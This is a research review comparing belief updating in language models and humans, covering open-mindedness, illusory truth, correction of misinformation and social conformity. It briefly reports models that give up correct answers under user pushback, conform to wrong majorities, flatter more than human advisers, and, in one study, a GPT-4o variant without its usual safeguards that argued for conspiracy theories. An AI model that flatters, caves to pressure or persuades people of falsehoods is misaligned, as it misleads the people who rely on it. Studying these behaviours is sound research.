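Comparisons between existing models give weaker evidence, but they don't suggest that coherence and good updating generally conflict. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that larger models come closer to Bayesian updating, and cites earlier work in which larger models also broke fewer laws of logic and probability. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways, so this doesn't show that coherence improved the updating.

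Training for accurate forecasts can also improve consistency. In experiments by Igoe and colleagues, when the original Qwen3 was given a supporting and an opposing result together, its response differed from the sum of its responses to each result alone by 7.5 decibans, a factor of about 5.7 in the odds. The difference was smaller in all three versions trained to forecast accurately.

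## How models compare with human open-mindedness

People, like models, must decide whether to accept what others tell them and when to change their minds. Philosophers and psychologists study how to make these decisions well in their work on open-mindedness.

### What open-mindedness means

The philosopher Jason Baehr regards open-mindedness as an intellectual virtue, a trait of good thinkers. Philosophy News' *What is Open-mindedness* quotes his definition of open-minded people as willing and, within limits, able to go beyond their usual view of a matter and take a different one seriously.

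Being open-minded about a subject presupposes having a usual way of seeing it. Someone who has never thought about nuclear power has no view to go beyond, so having no opinion is not open-mindedness. Agreeing with whoever spoke last is not open-mindedness either. A juror who joins the majority to keep the peace may not have considered either side's case. An open-minded juror can take the defence's case seriously, find it weak and vote to convict. In *The Structure of Open-Mindedness* (2011), Baehr warns that open-mindedness might not be a virtue on some ways of understanding it. If it meant giving every claim equal weight, for instance, an open-minded person would be credulous.

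*Open mindedness as a corrective virtue* builds on Philippa Foot's idea that virtues compensate for common human failings. Courage corrects people's tendency to flee when they should stand firm, and open-mindedness corrects confirmation bias, their tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. By this reasoning, a model that abandons right answers whenever a user objects needs more firmness, not more willingness to reconsider.

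Psychologists study a related trait called actively open-minded thinking. Baron and Streicher (2021) describe it in *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking* as a set of standards for how to think. It includes considering other opinions, looking at evidence against one's own beliefs and being willing to leave a question open. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) recommend one in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* with 13 statements, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly). Agreeing that changing one's mind is a sign of weakness, for example, lowers the score.

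People who score high on the questionnaire do better on many tests of reasoning. Scores on a 30-item version correlated with performance on all 20 parts of a broad test of rational thinking, and predicted performance on 17 of them even after Stanovich and Toplak's group accounted for cognitive ability. In the experiments in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013), people estimated uncertain quantities and could often gather information first. High scorers gathered more information and made better estimates.

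Erceg, Vrhovnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Development and initial validation of a situational judgment test* that open-mindedness questionnaires mainly show which standards people accept, not whether they follow them. Scores don't predict how well people avoid myside bias, the tendency to judge arguments in favour of one's own side, even though avoiding it is central to open-mindedness. A model's answers would be even weaker evidence, because it could repeat the many descriptions of good thinking in its training text.

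Open-mindedness also differs from agreeableness, the personality trait of being cooperative and considerate. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. The participants' agreeableness had no clear effect on how much their views changed. When six language models played the same participants, agreeableness did predict how much views changed for two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B. Those two models apparently treated agreeable people as easier to persuade than they are.

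### Accepting a claim before checking it

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* summarises the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that understanding a claim already means accepting it. In this theory, rejecting the claim is a separate, later step that takes time and attention, so a tired or hurried person may never do it.

In Gilbert's best-known experiment, participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When a second task interrupted them, they later mistook false definitions for true ones more often than the reverse. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the experiment with real-world claims and found the same pattern for plausible claims but the opposite for implausible ones. Few participants in the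 original experiment could have judged how plausible a definition of a Hopi word was, so they couldn't use plausibility to guard against false claims, as people normally can.

Gilbert's theory still has supporters. *Belief*, a philosophical defence of it, argues that distracted people reason from what they read, as they would from a belief, rather than just remembering it.

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue the opposite, that people have mental mechanisms for judging what they hear. These mechanisms keep communication worthwhile, because people depend heavily on what others tell them and others may be mistaken or lying. Mercier (2017) reviewed the psychological evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* and concluded that the mechanisms work well. People compare a message with what they already believe, and they trust speakers according to their competence and good will.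 Gilbert's participants had little relevant knowledge and, when interrupted, little time, so his results are compatible with people being vigilant in everyday conditions.

Language models also resist implausible claims better than plausible ones. But the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on false documents usually came to believe the claims, despite warnings that the models could recognise when shown them in a prompt. This resembles Gilbert's distracted reader, who understands a claim but does not go on to reject it, although the causes differ. The reader lacks time for a check they could otherwise make, whereas training a model to predict a document includes no such check.

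A person who comes across conflicting claims can choose what to read next and look for a second opinion, which is much of what actively open-minded thinkers do well. During pretraining, a model learns from whatever text its developers supply. It can look for more evidence only once it is in use, and only if it has a search tool.

### Repetition and memory for sources

People rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones. Hasher and colleagues discovered this illusory truth effect in 1977, when students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements higher than the others, whether or not the statements were true.

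Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that researchers had left some weak results unpublished, and after correcting for this they estimated that repeating a statement raises its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal curve, a random rating of a repeated statement would be higher than a random rating of a new one about 60% of the time. The effect was about as large for true statements as for false ones, so repetition makes people more likely to believe a statement without helping them tell whether it is true.

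The size of the effect depends mainly on what happens when people first see a statement.

| At first exposure | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| People only read or hear the statement | 0.47 |
| They do an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| They judge whether it is true | 0.10 |
| They see a sign that it is true | 0.70 |
| They see a sign that it is false | −0.18 |

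In the last case, people on average rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. These averages come from different studies, which also differed in other ways. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference.

The illusory truth effect can also last. In Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), *The Trajectory of Truth*, repeated statements had an average truth rating of 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the difference was present immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed participants statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings rose with the number of repetitions.

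*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) adapted this kind of experiment to four models. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, with one post appearing in every feed. It then rated that post and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers also collected ratings of importance, interest and sentiment, because familiarity might improve a model's overall opinion of a post. The table shows how much higher the models rated repeated posts than new ones.

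| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma came closest to the human pattern, because its truth ratings rose the most. Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly less than its importance ratings, so it seems to have favoured familiar posts in general. Repetition had no detectable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. This human bias therefore appears in some models but not others, and may also depend on the setting. All four models are small, and the other posts in the feed accounted for as much of the variation in ratings as the statements did. Repetition swayed most models in the earlier experiments with conflicting documents, but those experiments required a choice between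 rival claims and this one did not.

Ye and colleagues note that the effect of labelling a source as unreliable may depend on whether people remember the label when they judge the claim. A model doesn't have this problem within a conversation, because the label stays in its context. Even so, most of the models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested repeated claims from sources they had good reason to distrust. Learning in training is more like human memory, because a model can retain a claim after losing any record of its source. The models that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained made more use of definitions with a reliable tag, but probes could not identify which tag a definition had carried.

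### How far people and models move

In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people often update too little. In a typical experiment, one bag holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and 8 are red and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that this is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the odds are

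(7/3)⁸⁻⁴ ≈ 30 to 1

which is a probability of 97%. Most people answer between 70% and 80%. They don't always err in this direction. Kahneman and Tversky later found that people who read a vivid description of someone often ignore how common that type of person is, and so move too far.

In Pohl and colleagues' study, participants often kept their views after reading the comments. The models were given each participant's real starting view and told to play that person. They changed their views more often than the participants did but in smaller steps, and most of the models ended up neutral too often. When the models also had to guess the starting views, none predicted the final ones accurately. Pohl and colleagues cite a similar result from Rieger and Roesler, whose models moved their estimates towards advice far more readily than people did. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to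 misleading nudges than humans* describes a game designed for people in which default choices and suggestions swayed AI agents much more than human players.

Other comparisons found a closer match. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) had people and models rate the same news headlines and calculated how much each rating changed after feedback. Across headlines and political groups, GPT 5.2's changes had a correlation of 0.86 with the human changes and were about as large. Gemma's changes had a similar correlation (0.85) but were smaller than the human ones.

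*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated, with GPT-4o and Claude, a study in which people judged a man and a woman on the same evidence. Both the people's and the models' answers were close to what Bayes' rule gave from their own assumptions, but both judged someone else who reasoned this way to be unfair. The models' accuracy is less impressive than it looks because, in one of the experiments, 99% of GPT-4o's answers and 96% of Claude's implied that the evidence would be impossible if the conclusion were false. That assumption makes the conclusion certain and leaves almost nothing to calculate.

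#### Which arguments change minds

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, only one reply had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and decided whether each reply changed their mind. The table shows results for three of the models, calculated from the study's error rates.

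| Model | Accepted replies that had persuaded the poster | Accepted replies that had not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 11 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 13 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 9 points |

Gemini changed its position more than twice as often as GLM, but was no better at identifying the replies that had persuaded people. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, had a gap of 18 points. People might also struggle to predict what would change a stranger's mind, and a persuasive reply may not be sound. The gap therefore measures how closely the models matched human reactions rather than how well they assessed evidence.

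People and models both favoured long replies and replies with links. But when a reply introduced words and ideas that the original post had not used, people were more likely to change their minds and models were less likely to. Since open-mindedness involves taking unfamiliar viewpoints seriously, this difference matters more than how often a model changed its mind.

### When someone withdraws a claim

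False information often continues to influence people after a correction. In the standard experiment, which Johnson and Seifert helped establish, people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report attributes the fire to carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says there were none. When asked what could have caused the explosions, many still mention the liquids. This happens even when they remember the correction, according to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*. Corrections help, but they often leave people more influenced by the claim than those who never read it, as *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes.

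*The continued influence effect and situation models* supports one explanation, that people build a mental model of the event and don't fully update it. Removing the liquids from this model leaves the fire without a cause. In an eye-tracking study, *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, reminding people of the original claim when correcting it reduced the claim's influence. This is evidence against an older worry that repeating a falsehood to correct it would make people believe it more.

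*Did he or didn't he?* found mixed evidence for this effect across three experiments, which tested whether a withdrawn accusation, such as that a man had had an affair, still affected people's impressions of him. Corrections can also leave a false belief weaker than it was originally. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for conspiracy theories. The researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This correction was much more thorough than a line in a news report.

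People can also quickly withdraw a conclusion when they learn that it depends on something they had taken for granted. In Ruth Byrne's 1989 suppression task, the library problem that Wilie and colleagues adapted for models, 96% of participants concluded that the student would study late. Only 38% did so when they also read that this depended on the library staying open, while the figure stayed at 96% when they instead read another possible reason for studying late. Many of the smaller models almost never withdrew the conclusion. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models resembled people more closely on another classic test of reasoning with "if". Both did better with rules about what someone may or must do than with rules that describe facts.

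The models that Park and colleagues tested often made the opposite mistake to the continued influence effect. When a user withdrew one reason for a conclusion, the models dropped the conclusion even though another reason still supported it. This doesn't show that models are better than people at discarding false claims, because the tasks differed. The models could see the whole conversation and were explicitly told to disregard a statement, while people in the warehouse experiment had to rely on memory and form their own explanation of the fire.

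### Social pressure and motives

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer, and went along with it about a third of the time. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found that frontier models conform too. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, they asked models the same question many times and compared the answers from before and after the models saw a made-up consensus.

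*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether a model's response to a majority depends on who is in it. It showed 12 open-weight models seven identical wrong answers to questions on perception, knowledge and reasoning. The answers were attributed either to the model's own group or to another group. The two groups were, for example, AI systems and humans, or just "Group Blue" and "Group Green". The table compares how often the models switched to the wrong answer with figures from Abrams and colleagues' 1990 experiment on people.

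| Source of the wrong answer | People | Models | Models with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Group membership affected models in the same direction as people but much less, and with written reasoning the average differences were no longer statistically clear. The models' lower rates don't show that they judge what others say better than people do, because the majority was always wrong and a model that ignored everyone would have scored zero. The human and model experiments also used different questions.

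People and models differ more in how they respond to a dissenter. In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. For models facing a wrong majority from their own group, a correct ally from that group left conformity almost unchanged, at 16.4%, and one from the other group raised it to 21.4%. An earlier study, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), found that models vary. Llama 3 70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six agents to three, but a single dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.0% to 39.9%.

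People often conform to fit in or avoid embarrassment. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) points out that models don't experience social approval as people do, so their conformity must come from learned habits, following instructions or estimates of who is reliable. People also treat some beliefs as part of who they are. Stanovich and Toplak's group call this belief identification and measure it by asking, for example, whether some beliefs are too important to give up no matter how good the case against them is. A model has no career or friendships to lose by admitting a mistake, but it can still act as if it does, as one model did when it favoured an answer only if the answer was labelled with that model's name.

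*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and AI agents working in pairs. People who gave their partner's judgement more weight were also less inclined to take credit for successes and to avoid blame for failures. This link was less than half as strong among the agents, which suggests that giving weight to a partner's judgement has different causes in people and agents.

Approval affects models indirectly, because human ratings guide their training. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people talked to a human or a model before deciding how to donate money. The models were more sycophantic than the human advisers, and people found sycophantic advisers of both kinds less manipulative. Donations were about the same with human advice, model advice or no advice.

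### Two kinds of learning and many viewpoints

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people and models make the same repeated choices with feedback. On average, both gave too little weight to rare events, but their choices showed that they did so for very different reasons.

Every comparison here is limited because a person's reading and conversations change the same memory, whereas a model learns slowly and lastingly in training but only temporarily within a conversation. Henderson and colleagues studied lasting memory and found that repetition still affected people after a month. Bouleimen and colleagues showed a model every post within one context, where it could still refer to all of them. The nearest equivalent to a month-old memory would be repetition in the training text, which *CogBias* (2026) treats as a parallel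 to the human effect.

A model can also express many viewpoints without holding any of them. Pohl and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both asked models to play particular people, so their results partly reflect the models' predictions of how those people would react. When Chen and colleagues gave the same models the same replies but asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became harder to persuade, so the difference came from the role.

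This ability also undermines one of the better measures of human open-mindedness. *The Ideological Turing Test* has people argue for a view they reject, on the assumption that those who do it convincingly have taken the other side seriously. A model that has learned to continue text by supporters of both sides may pass easily, whichever side it would take if asked directly. Passing would not be enough under Baehr's definition, because open-minded people move from a standpoint of their own to consider another. A researcher would first have to establish that the model has a belief on the subject, which it states and acts on when it has not been given a role.
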